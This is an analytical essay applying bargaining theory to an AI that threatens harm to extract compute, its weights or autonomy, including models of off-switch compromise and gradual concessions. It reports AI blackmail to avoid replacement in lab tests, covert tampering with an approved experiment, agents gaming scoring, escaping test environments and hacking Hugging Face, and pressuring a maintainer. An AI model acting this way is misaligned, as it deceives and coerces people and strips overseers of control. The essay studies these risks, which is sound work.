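# Conceding compute, weights or autonomy to an AI extortionist: shifting power and the commitment problem

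## The threat, the promise and why the promise may fail

An AI system that could disable a country's power grid might threaten to do so unless the government gives it a data centre, and promise to leave the grid alone if it gets one. If the government refuses, it will find out whether the AI was bluffing. If it hands over the data centre, it will be relying on a promise from an AI that now has more computing power.

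How much that promise is worth depends partly on what the government concedes under threat. The concession could be compute (the processing power on which AI systems run), the AI's own weights (the learned numbers that make up the system, which anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run), autonomy (freedom from human oversight), or just money or a promise of later payment. Several of these could make the AI stronger, and a stronger AI has less reason to keep a bargain it made when it was weak.

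Most of the theory comes from political scientists, who have studied this commitment problem between states for decades. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies part of it to conflict between AI systems and humanity. Nobody seems to have published a model of an AI that extorts compute or autonomy in return for restraint, so some extrapolation from states to AI is needed here.

### Restraint from attack and restraint from new demands

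*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, defines trade and extortion by comparison with a default, which is what happens if the two sides do nothing. Trade leaves each side better off than the default, while an extortionist threatens to leave the other side worse off than the default unless it receives some resource. In the essay's example, Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and Alice can wipe out Bob's savings by pressing a button, which would cost her $500. She demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Bob has to judge whether she would press it despite the cost. He also has to judge whether paying would protect him, since Alice would still have the button afterward.

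Scholars of coercion have mostly studied threats. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that the promise matters as much, a point they take from the economist Thomas Schelling. His example is "One more step and I shoot", which gives the other person a reason to stop only if stopping keeps him safe. Schelling also saw that the promise has two parts. Someone who orders an opponent to move back a mile is promising not to shoot if he complies, and also that "I won't try again for the second mile".

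In the grid case, the AI makes two promises, and it could break either one while keeping the other. *Restraint from attack* is the promise not to carry out its threat or seize control by force. *Restraint from new demands* is the promise not to ask for more once humans have met its demands. For example, the AI could leave the grid running indefinitely but demand another data centre every year.

Targets may doubt a coercer's promise not to attack, even though it looks like the easier promise to keep. American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, by different counts. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), attributes much of the failure to targets who expected to suffer whether or not they complied. Pauly thinks bargaining theorists, who have tended to take restraint for granted, are too quick to do so. They reason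 that punishment also has drawbacks for the punisher, so a coercer that already has what it wanted should not bother. Libya shows why a target might expect to suffer even after complying. It gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 after long American and British efforts to reassure Muammar Qaddafi. Eight years later, when Libya no longer had the programme to bargain with, American and British air power helped to topple him.

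Strength makes a coercer's threats more believable but its promises less so. Cebul and colleagues point out that a coercer that would probably win a fight can threaten again, and its target knows this. They tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imagined crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers varied which side was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam. A stronger China made more credible threats and less credible promises, and a record of restraint made its promises more credible. The study surveyed members of the public about a hypothetical crisis, but the researchers expect leaders to lean the same way. An AI making its first demand would be strong but have no record of restraint.

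### A bargain in one round

Whether the AI's threat is believable depends on what the AI could expect from open conflict. In the grid case, "fighting" means that the AI carries out its threat and humans try to shut it down until one side prevails. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the standard one-round model of two states disputing territory, which applies to this case with little difficulty.

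Let the total value of everything that the AI and humans both want to control be 1, and let q be the AI's initial share. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p, which measures its power. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the total, and the winner takes the rest. The value of fighting is therefore p(1 − d) for the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) for humans.

Take p = 0.3 and d = 0.2. The AI can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from a fight, so it will accept any share of at least 0.24. Humans can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so they will give up as much as 0.44 to avoid one. Any division between 0.24 and 0.44 suits both sides better than fighting does. The width of that range is 0.2, which is exactly d, and it would be d for any other value of p, because 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) minus p(1 − d) always comes to d. This is the bargaining surplus, the amount that the two sides save between them by not fighting. As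 long as fighting destroys something, a deal exists. (Goldstein prints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what the second party gets from fighting, 0.56 here, and not the most it would concede.)

Powell calls a side *dissatisfied* if it expects more from fighting than from living with the present division. An AI that holds a share of 0.10 but expects 0.24 from fighting is dissatisfied, so humans have reason to take its threat seriously. To satisfy it, they need to concede at least another 0.14. If the AI already holds 0.30, the same threat is empty, because carrying it out would cut the AI's expected share to 0.24, just as pressing the button would cost Alice money. Humans become dissatisfied once the AI holds more than 0.44, so neither side wants a fight when the AI's share is between 0.24 and 0.44.

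The size of the concession within this range depends on who proposes it. In Powell's version the threatened state makes the offer, so it concedes the minimum and keeps the whole surplus. That would leave humans with 0.76, compared with 0.56 from fighting. But an extortionist usually makes the demand itself, and a dissatisfied AI that could make one final demand would ask for close to 0.44.

Using a single number d for the damage also ignores how unequal the two sides' losses might be. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which started this line of research, gives each side its own loss from conflict, c, measured against the value of what is at stake. The range then runs from p minus the first side's loss to p plus the second side's. A blackout would probably hurt humans far more than an AI that had arranged its own electricity supply. If the loss is 0.05 for the AI and 0.30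 for humans, the range at p = 0.3 runs from 0.25 to 0.60. The AI is no more likely to win than before, but humans will now concede much more to avoid a conflict.

Some concessions are hard to divide. Humans can lease out half a data centre, but they either release a copy of the weights or they don't. Powell shows that a deal still exists, because the two sides could draw lots. If the AI gets the disputed thing with probability 0.3 and there is no fight, the deal is worth 0.3 to the AI and 0.7 to humans, which is more than either can expect from fighting. But whoever loses the draw may refuse to accept the result.

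All of this assumes that both sides agree on p. Suppose the AI puts p at 0.6 and humans put it at 0.1. The AI will then accept no less than 0.48 and humans will offer no more than 0.28, so no deal is possible. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely with AI, whose capabilities are hard to measure and easy to bluff about. Goldstein also limits the analysis to AI systems of roughly human-level power, arguing that bargaining models are of little use when one party is so strong that it would lose almost nothing by fighting.

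### A second round with a stronger AI

Uncertainty, including disagreement about p, cannot be the only thing that stops a deal. In the one-round model, when both sides know p, the threatened side always does better to concede than to fight, however much it has to hand over. Powell finds this hard to reconcile with Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it learned what Hitler wanted.

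Fearon's answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop that side from doing so. He describes three situations that produce this problem, and each has a counterpart in the grid case.

The simplest commitment problem arises when whoever strikes first has an advantage. Fearon's illustration is a pair of gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Suppose that the AI wins with probability 0.5 if it attacks first and 0.1 if humans reach the off-switch first, and that each side loses 0.1 of the total value by fighting. The AI needs a share of at least 0.4 to prefer waiting to attacking, but humans would rather attack than leave it with more than 0.2. No division satisfies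 both, so they cannot commit to peace even though neither side is growing stronger. Repeated dealings do not help, because the loser may not survive to the next one. Fearon doubts that this problem has often been decisive between states, whose leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. It may matter more between humans and a system that they can switch off in seconds.

In the second situation, one side grows stronger with time. German leaders in 1914 watched Russia's army improve and feared what Russia could demand later. Fearon concludes that this fear made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. The AI equivalent is outside growth, a rise in the AI's power that happens whether or not humans concede anything. Goldstein expects a lot of it, because more data and computing power make models more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, and because AI systems increasingly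 help to improve AI systems.

The third situation is closest to the AI's demand for a data centre, because the concession itself would strengthen the side that receives it. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Goldstein sees the same structure in two likely disputes between AI and humanity, over whether an AI may improve itself and whether humans may keep an off-switch. Any compromise in either dispute would also shift power between the two sides.

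In a second round of the grid case, humans have handed over the data centre, which raises the AI's chance of prevailing from 0.3 to 0.6. The AI can now expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from a fight. Humans would have conceded at most 0.44 in the first round, so any deal they would have accepted then now gives the AI less than it expects from fighting. It can credibly threaten the grid again. Fighting is now worth only 0.32 to humans, so they will concede more, up to a total of 0.68.

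The AI need not have lied when it made its promise. It asked for one data centre when its position could support no larger demand, and its position is now stronger. It may also leave the grid on throughout and still make new demands. Fearon argues similarly that a declining state goes to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but it could have bargained much harder if it had controlled Saudi oil as well as Kuwait's.

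Humans who expect a second demand will take it into account when they respond to the first. Conceding now means conceding more later from a weaker position, whereas the AI would still lose a fight now seven times out of ten. The AI would like to promise that it will demand nothing beyond its first data centre, and humans would like to believe it, but both know that the AI will be able to extract more once humans have conceded. If the expected loss of power is large enough compared with the losses from conflict, humans refuse the first demand and fight, and both sides end up worse off than if the promise had been binding. If the shift in power is smaller, the two sides can avoid conflict, and humans may sensibly concede twice. Powell derives the exact condition that separates the two cases, and Fearon has a version with many rounds.

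In Fearon's argument, both sides understand each other's motives. The declining side distrusts the promise because of the position the other side will be in once it is stronger, so a perfect reading of the AI's present intentions would not solve the problem unless it also showed what the AI would do with more power. The argument also depends on the declining side being unable to commit. If it could bind itself to fight rather than accept a second, larger demand, its position in the second round would not get worse, and it would have no reason to fight in the first. If humans cannot credibly refuse to give an AI a second data centre, giving it the first is more dangerous.

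*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in also encourages others to try extortion, so meeting a $10,000 demand can cost well over $10,000. A two-party model leaves out this added cost.

### Blackmail in tests and outside them

People take the premise seriously mainly because AI models have already blackmailed people in laboratory tests. The best-known evidence is a study of "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2025. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the set-up. The researchers put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies as email agents. In the blackmail scenario, the emails showed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Some versions included emails from colleagues who had tried and failed to change his mind.

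Claude's message to Kyle ended with "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." This sentence combines a threat, a demand for continued operation and a promise not to attack. It doesn't rule out new demands, and the model would still have had the evidence of the affair if Kyle had cancelled the wipe.

Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Salib notes that no model blackmailed anyone in control runs without a threat of replacement. The high rates are weak evidence of how often a deployed model would resort to blackmail, because the researchers had deliberately closed off the alternatives, and many of the models would probably otherwise have tried persuasion first. The models may also have recognised a test, but that would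 not be especially reassuring, since they blackmailed less often in the runs where they suspected one.

Newer models mostly do not resort to blackmail in this scenario, but the reasons are only partly encouraging. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the Claude 4 models' behaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no practice at acting through tools. The model seems to have treated the blackmail set-up as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. Training the model on examples of it behaving well when similarly tempted cut the average rate of misconduct across three tests from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which it also explained its ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on scenarios like the test, but it still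 misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models.

A low score on the original scenario now proves little. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that all four models it tested refused to blackmail under ordinary prompting, and attributes this to the scenario having been public for so long that developers train against it. But in *TrustMI* (October 2026), a study of how far assistants trust their users, the open model Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76 percent of runs of the blackmail scenario, while five other open models never did. Adjusting Qwen's trust with the study's method changed its rate to as low as 8 percent or as high as 92 percent.

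Researchers looking for new failures have found kinds other than extortion. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested recent models in new simulations, including one where the model had objected to an experiment that its team then approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It didn't need to threaten anyone, because it had enough access to interfere directly.

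No AI appears to be on record as having extorted compute, weights or autonomy for itself outside a test, but the public record is not conclusive because victims of extortion have reasons to keep quiet. In the nearest real case, recounted by Lynch and colleagues, a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent tried to coerce him into accepting the code by publishing a personal attack on him, but it did not seek compute, weights or autonomy.

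In another 2026 case, the ransomware attack JadePuffer, the security company Sysdig documented an AI agent that broke into a server, encrypted the victim's files and wrote a ransom note demanding money, with a Bitcoin address. Sizov (2026) reports in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* that a human had set up the operation and picked the victim. Mawson (2026), in *AI breaks through to the other side*, describes an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, taking access without asking anyone for it.

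## How compute, weights and autonomy turn into leverage

The two-round example assumed that one data centre raises the AI's chance of prevailing from 0.3 to 0.6. Nobody has measured the real effect, which would vary with the AI and the data centre. There is better evidence on whether a concession is likely to strengthen an AI gradually or all at once, and on whether humans could take the concession back.

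A power function, p(x), gives the AI's probability of prevailing when it holds a share x of resources. If p(x) rises smoothly, a slightly larger share makes the AI slightly stronger. A *jump* is a concession that raises the AI's power by a large step, out of proportion to what humans gave. Humans can often keep making concessions to an AI that grows stronger in small steps, but a large enough jump can make it rational to fight before the jump happens. Compute fits this notation because it comes in units and an AI can hold a share of it. Weights and autonomy fit less well. Permission to act without asking can't be measured as a share, so for autonomy x can only rank concessions from smaller to larger.

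### Compute

When humans concede compute, they give the AI time on specialised chips. They might grant it a quota on machines they own and run, or hand over the machines. The AI can use the chips to run more copies of itself, think faster or do research that improves AI.

The number of copies is the easiest to estimate. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run with its GPT-5 model. OpenAI had computing power for running models equivalent to roughly 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch estimated that this could produce about 19 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. It converted tokens to workers in two ways. Eight hours of human thought at 380 words a minute comes to about 240,000 tokens, which would mean 80 million workers. But GPT-5 uses many more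 tokens than that to do a day's worth of human programming, and on that basis the estimate is between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

That is about 15 workers per chip, so a data centre with 10,000 such chips would give the AI the equivalent of 150,000 workers, with an interval of about 8,000 to 6 million. The equivalence holds only for tasks that GPT-5 could do, which in 2025 left out much of what would matter in a conflict. More recent estimates are larger because there are more chips. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, an overview of the group's research, includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

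An AI could trade some of these copies for speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 percent of its compute. That speed could matter a great deal in a dispute over an off-switch, because officials who took an hour to decide whether to use the switch would give each copy the equivalent of 50 hours to prepare.

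A jump seems most likely in research. By Epoch's rough count, the leading AI companies together had around 10,000 employees in 2025, and not all of them were researchers. Even a small fraction of 7 million digital workers would outnumber them. If those digital workers could do the same work, they might speed up AI progress, which would produce better AI researchers and speed it up further. Epoch's July 2026 work gives a reason to expect a smaller effect, because millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide up a problem and combine the results, which could limit what the extra ones add. If it does, p(x) flattens out as the AI's share of compute grows.

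The best evidence on what many copies can do together comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, and each was supposed to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them made contact on a message board that OpenAI had not provided. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to trick the scoring system. One agent acted as a manager and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own results so that the rest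 could learn something.

According to METR, the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This suggests power may rise faster than the number of copies, at least over some range. But the agents sometimes came into conflict, and by the end of the period METR studied they had not found the general-purpose cheat they wanted. METR is unsure how much of the coordination helped them. The agents were pursuing test scores, so the incident is weak evidence of how well a similar group would do against people trying to stop it.

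It does show that an AI may hold more than humans have given it. The agents used a machine that an unrelated customer had rented from a cloud company, and they communicated through the channel that was never meant for communication. A government that grants an AI 10,000 chips should therefore treat that number as a minimum when estimating x.

Conceding a fixed number of chips also gives the AI more power over time. Epoch finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Some of that decline probably comes from cheaper chips, which wouldn't make an existing data centre more capable. The rest comes from better models and software, which would let the AI do more with the same machines. Humans could keep exactly to the agreed quota and still face a stronger AI a year later, because outside progress would make the chips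 they had already conceded more useful.

Compute is easy to divide. Humans can grant anything from one chip for an hour to a whole data centre, and anyone with money can rent most amounts in between. Paying an AI in money may therefore be much the same as paying it in compute, if it can find someone to rent to it. A payment would have to be large to matter at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a $10 million ransom would be about a thousandth of that.

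Humans can also take compute back for as long as they run the machines. Activity in the Hugging Face attack fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators METR had identified. A lack of useful results also contributed to the drop. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. But OpenAI reports that agents went on to compromise more of its own systems after that date, and the messages on the board remained after the agents that wrote them had stopped running. Withdrawing compute stops whatever is running on it but doesn't undo what the AI has already learned, earned or copied elsewhere.

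### A copy of the weights

While a developer has the only copy of the weights, the developer decides where the system runs and can stop it by shutting down its own machines. An AI that gets a copy outside human custody can run on any suitable hardware and make further copies. Half the weights are useless without the rest, so humans give up this control all at once unless a third party holds the copy in escrow.

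How much that step increases the AI's power depends on the hardware it can reach, because weights do nothing until a machine runs them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so most of it was outside three of the companies with the most reason to watch for a rogue copy. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories may capture a much larger share within a few years. An AI that took over compute elsewhere would still have to keep control of it. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of an earlier METR assessment, agents inside four leading companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026, but could not have protected them from a determined effort to shut them down.

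Models have become more capable since then, but the finding is still relevant to extortion. An AI that escapes has to hide, while one that receives its weights under a deal may get a place to run them openly and a promise that nobody will interfere. The concession could then be worth more to it than an escape. Weights and compute are also worth more together than apart, so a government that has already conceded one should expect conceding the other to move p further than it would have alone.

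The difficulty of stopping a widely spread AI is a fair measure of what humans stand to lose when weights leave their custody. The RAND Corporation's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three emergency measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse. Ordinary buildings would weaken the effect by an unpredictable amount, and data centres may be especially well shielded. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike. The pulse might also harm the people fighting the AI more than the AI, which could restore itself from backups.

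Shutting down the internet, if it worked, would stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. But the internet has more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, many of them outside American control, and a capable AI could probably find routes that remained open. Even a successful shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate, the rogue AI", and humans would then have to find and delete the copies without using the internet.

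Vermeer's third option is to deploy software that uses up the computing power the AI needs or hunts down its copies. This looks more promising than the other two, partly because humans could run such software in whole data centres while the AI "might need to scrounge for resources among disparate devices". But nobody has built such a program, and one autonomous enough to beat a rogue AI might also be beyond human control. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective.

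*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former American officials and policy analysts played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players later learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through digital systems worldwide. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. They also thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down affected machinery, and were unsure how to communicate with the agents or what the agents' goals might be.

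Both pieces of research assume the bad outcome from the start. Vermeer posits an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and can survive without human maintainers. Players in the exercise started from the premise that the agents were already everywhere. Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. The research is therefore more useful for judging how bad things could get after a release of weights than how likely that outcome is. A single copy on one known machine would be much easier to deal with.

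*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from cases where it would be "impossible". Once weights are released, humans can never be sure they have deleted every copy. They may still be able to regain control, but this gets harder with every machine the AI reaches.

In the bargaining model, conceding the weights raises p, the AI's chance of winning. It also raises what humans would lose by fighting, because their remaining options involve shutting down systems they depend on. In the earlier example with unequal losses, p and the human loss were both 0.30, so humans would concede at most 0.60. If conceding the weights raises both to 0.45, they would concede up to 0.90. Half of that increase comes from the AI's better chance of winning, and half from the greater damage humans would do to themselves in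 trying to win. The numbers are invented, but the RAND research suggests that both p and the human loss would rise.

### Autonomy and the off-switch

An AI gains autonomy whenever humans check less of what it does or let it do more without asking. A small concession might let it run one kind of task without a person approving each step. A larger one might give it open access to the internet, control over money or permission to change its own training. In the most extreme case, humans give up the ability to switch it off.

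The smaller concessions are easy to divide and, in theory, easy to withdraw, but autonomy also leaves humans knowing less about how the AI uses it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a set of hacking challenges with internet access on and the models' safety filters off. According to the institute, as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to get malicious code into a software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer.

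The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. But the activity went on from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical report quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), and the institute detected it only on the last day. It took that long even though professional testers were watching a system they had reason to distrust. An AI that had bargained for less oversight would probably go unnoticed for longer.

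Humans also grant autonomy by accident. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which it told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. The problem continued in October 2026, when agents in an outside company's alignment test probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. None of these agents had extorted anything, but the incidents suggest that the slope of p(x) can be hard for humans to see, because a permission that looks minor may give an AI access to much more than anyone intended.

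Goldstein is most concerned with two larger concessions, the right to self-improve and the off-switch. He argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with greater abilities and impossible to pursue once someone has switched you off, so an AI would be likely to want self-improvement and resist an off-switch whatever its other goals. Any compromise on either would shift power at least slightly. Goldstein therefore concludes that "No obvious compromise is possible" on self-improvement, and that compromise over an off-switch would be unusually difficult.

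Self-improvement shifts power toward the AI, but a limited amount is still a possible compromise, because the shift is a problem only if it gives the AI a reason to reopen the deal. In the one-round example, an AI that holds a share of 0.30 is satisfied, because fighting is worth only 0.24 to it. If humans let it improve until p rises from 0.3 to 0.35, fighting would be worth 0.28, still less than its share. The AI becomes dissatisfied only when p passes 0.375. If humans had originally conceded only the minimum of 0.24, the rise to 0.35 would make the AI dissatisfied at once, but they could satisfy it with another 0.04 and would much prefer that to a fight. A long series of such steps raises problems that one step does not.

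Goldstein's paper contains much of this answer. It cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational parties may be able to bargain their way through a continuous shift in power, and cites the political scientist Jack Levy on why a declining state has much less reason to attack a rival whose growth is limited. It also proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities to prevent war, which is a compromise between no self-improvement and unlimited self-improvement.

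Goldstein is more convincing when he doubts that humans could hold an AI to the limit. They can count chips and training runs, but the agreement has to limit capability, which he thinks is hard to measure and liable to improve suddenly. If an AI that was supposed to move from 0.30 to 0.35 ends up at 0.60, the compromise has failed even though the AI may have followed every rule. While the weights stay in their custody, humans have one remedy, going back to an earlier version, but they lose it if they have also conceded a copy of the weights.

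An off-switch is harder to compromise over, because its value lies in being used first. In the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, the AI wants a share of at least 0.4 and humans will tolerate no more than 0.2, so no deal is possible. Suppose humans agree to a weaker switch, such as one that covers only some of the AI's copies. If humans use this switch first, the AI's chance of winning is 0.3 instead of 0.1, so they will now tolerate a share of up to 0.4. A deal is then possible at exactly 0.4, because humans have given up part of their advantage.

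Humans might not want the deal, because it leaves them with 0.6, whereas using the full-strength switch at once would be worth 0.8 to them. But if the AI attacks first, fighting is worth only 0.4 to them. If each side is equally likely to move first, fighting is worth 0.6 on average, the same as the deal. Humans should therefore refuse to weaken the switch if they think they are more likely to move first, and accept if they think the AI is. This extends Fearon's argument to a case he did not consider. It supports Goldstein only in part, because a compromise exists but the side that currently has the upper hand has no reason to agree to it.

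Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building kill switches, but that researchers do not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them. An AI that was sure it could evade a kill switch would have little reason to demand its removal, so such a demand is some evidence that the AI expects the switch to work.

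Humans could also weaken the off switch by requiring a second official's approval or promising a day's notice before using it. A day's notice makes little difference if the weights are secure and the AI can do little harm in that time, but it amounts to giving up the switch if the AI can use the day to copy itself elsewhere. Once the switch is completely gone, humans can restore it only with the AI's agreement or by force, and by then force is less likely to succeed.

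### The concessions compared

The table treats compute as two concessions and autonomy as three, because the differences within each are as large as the differences between them.

| Concession | Can humans give it in small amounts? | Can humans take it back? | Likely shape of p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute on machines that humans run | Yes, down to one chip for an hour | Yes, but not what the AI has already done with it | Gradual, with a possible jump if the AI can use it to improve AI |
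| Compute on machines that the AI controls | Yes | Only by force or by cutting off power and supplies | As above, but higher, since humans cannot switch the machines off |
| A copy of the weights outside human custody | No | No | One jump, larger if the AI can reach a lot of hardware |
| Fewer checks on particular tasks | Yes | Mostly, if humans notice misuse in time | Gradual, with steep stretches that are hard to see in advance |
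| The right to self-improve | In principle, if humans can measure capability | Partly, by restoring an earlier version while they hold the weights | Gradual at first, with jumps likely later |
| Removal of the off-switch | Partly, by narrowing or delaying it | Only with the AI's agreement or by force | One jump, small if the switch would not have worked |

The last column is entirely judgement, since nobody has estimated p(x) for any AI system. The entries on dividing and withdrawing compute follow from how data centres work, and those on weights from how easily files can be copied. The entries on autonomy are less certain, because they rely on a few incidents from 2026 in which agents were taking tests, and an AI that had bargained for its freedom might use it more carefully.

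## When power is conceded in small steps

The AI in the two-round example doubled its strength overnight. An AI that asks for a few chips at a time gains strength more gradually, but it can keep asking. Humans who hand over the first few chips might reasonably worry that the demands will never end, and wonder whether to fight at once while they are still strong.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that divide territory, where each gain in land improves a state's odds in any later war. In the model, the states never fight if power rises smoothly with territory and concessions can be as small as they like. But the weaker state may still lose everything through a long series of small concessions, each of which it was right to make. The mathematics carries over directly if the AI takes the place of the state making demands, though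 it is less clear that the assumptions still hold.

### How each demand is set

The game runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the AI holds a share x of everything both sides want and demands a new share y. If humans accept, the AI gets y and humans get 1 − y for that round, and the AI starts the next round holding y. If humans fight, the AI wins with probability p(x), which depends on its old share rather than the one it just demanded. Fearon uses the old share because a state needs time to turn new territory into military strength. The winner holds everything from then on, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by a one-time amount c.

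Both sides care less about later rounds than about the present one. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a benefit in the next round as a fraction of its value now. If δ is 0.9, a benefit is worth 90 percent as much one round from now and 81 percent as much two rounds from now. If holding everything for one round is worth 1, holding it forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

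The value of fighting for humans is their chance of winning times the value of holding everything, minus the cost:

(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c

If they accept instead, they get 1 − y for one round and then face another demand. The AI will again ask for as much as they will bear, so the next round will be worth exactly as much to them as fighting would be at that point. The AI's best demand is therefore the y that makes accepting and fighting equally good for humans:

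(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − y) + δ[(1 − p(y))/(1 − δ) − c]

A larger demand lowers the right-hand side because humans keep less this round and are weaker in the next. If p is continuous, the right-hand side falls smoothly as y rises, so there is always a demand at which the left- and right-hand sides are equal. This demand can be smaller than x, in which case the AI gives something back. Humans have no reason to fight over it, and the AI has no reason to provoke a fight by asking for more. Humans get only what a fight would have given them, so the whole bargaining surplus goes to the AI, as Powell notes in restating the model.

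### An AI that starts with a fifth of everything

With the simplest power function, p(x) = x, an AI with a fifth of the resources has a one-in-five chance of winning. If δ is 0.9 and fighting lowers humans' payoff by 2, equal to two rounds' worth of all the resources, then fighting an AI at 0.2 is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 to humans.

Suppose the AI demands 0.22, leaving humans 0.78 this round. Fighting in the next round would be worth 0.78 × 10 − 2 = 5.8, or 5.22 after discounting. Accepting is therefore worth 0.78 + 5.22 = 6, the same as fighting now, so humans are just willing to accept and would reject any larger demand. Solving the equation for p(x) = x shows that every later demand adds the same amount, c(1 − δ)², which is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 here.

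The last column of the table shows what would happen if the AI were demanding something that did not affect its power.

| After round | AI's share | Humans' value of fighting | AI's share if it did not affect power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.20 | 6.0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 5.8 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 31 | 1.00 | – | 0.40 |

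After 30 rounds, humans who fight have a 20 percent chance of winning a prize worth 10, but they lose 2 by fighting whether or not they win. Their expected gain from fighting is zero, so the AI can take the rest at once.

Fearon's draft has humans give up everything later, when the AI holds 0.98. To test whether they would, he sets y to 1 in the right-hand side of the equation, which gives −δc, or −1.8. This subtracts the losses from a war in the next round, even though humans would have nothing left to fight over. By his own rules the game ends once one side holds everything, so giving up is worth 0 to humans, not −1.8. They therefore give up when p(x) reaches 1 − c(1 − δ), or 0.8, rather than 1 − c(1 − δ)², or 0.98. The correction moves the end from round 40 to round 31. The slices before that point stay the same size, and there is still no war.

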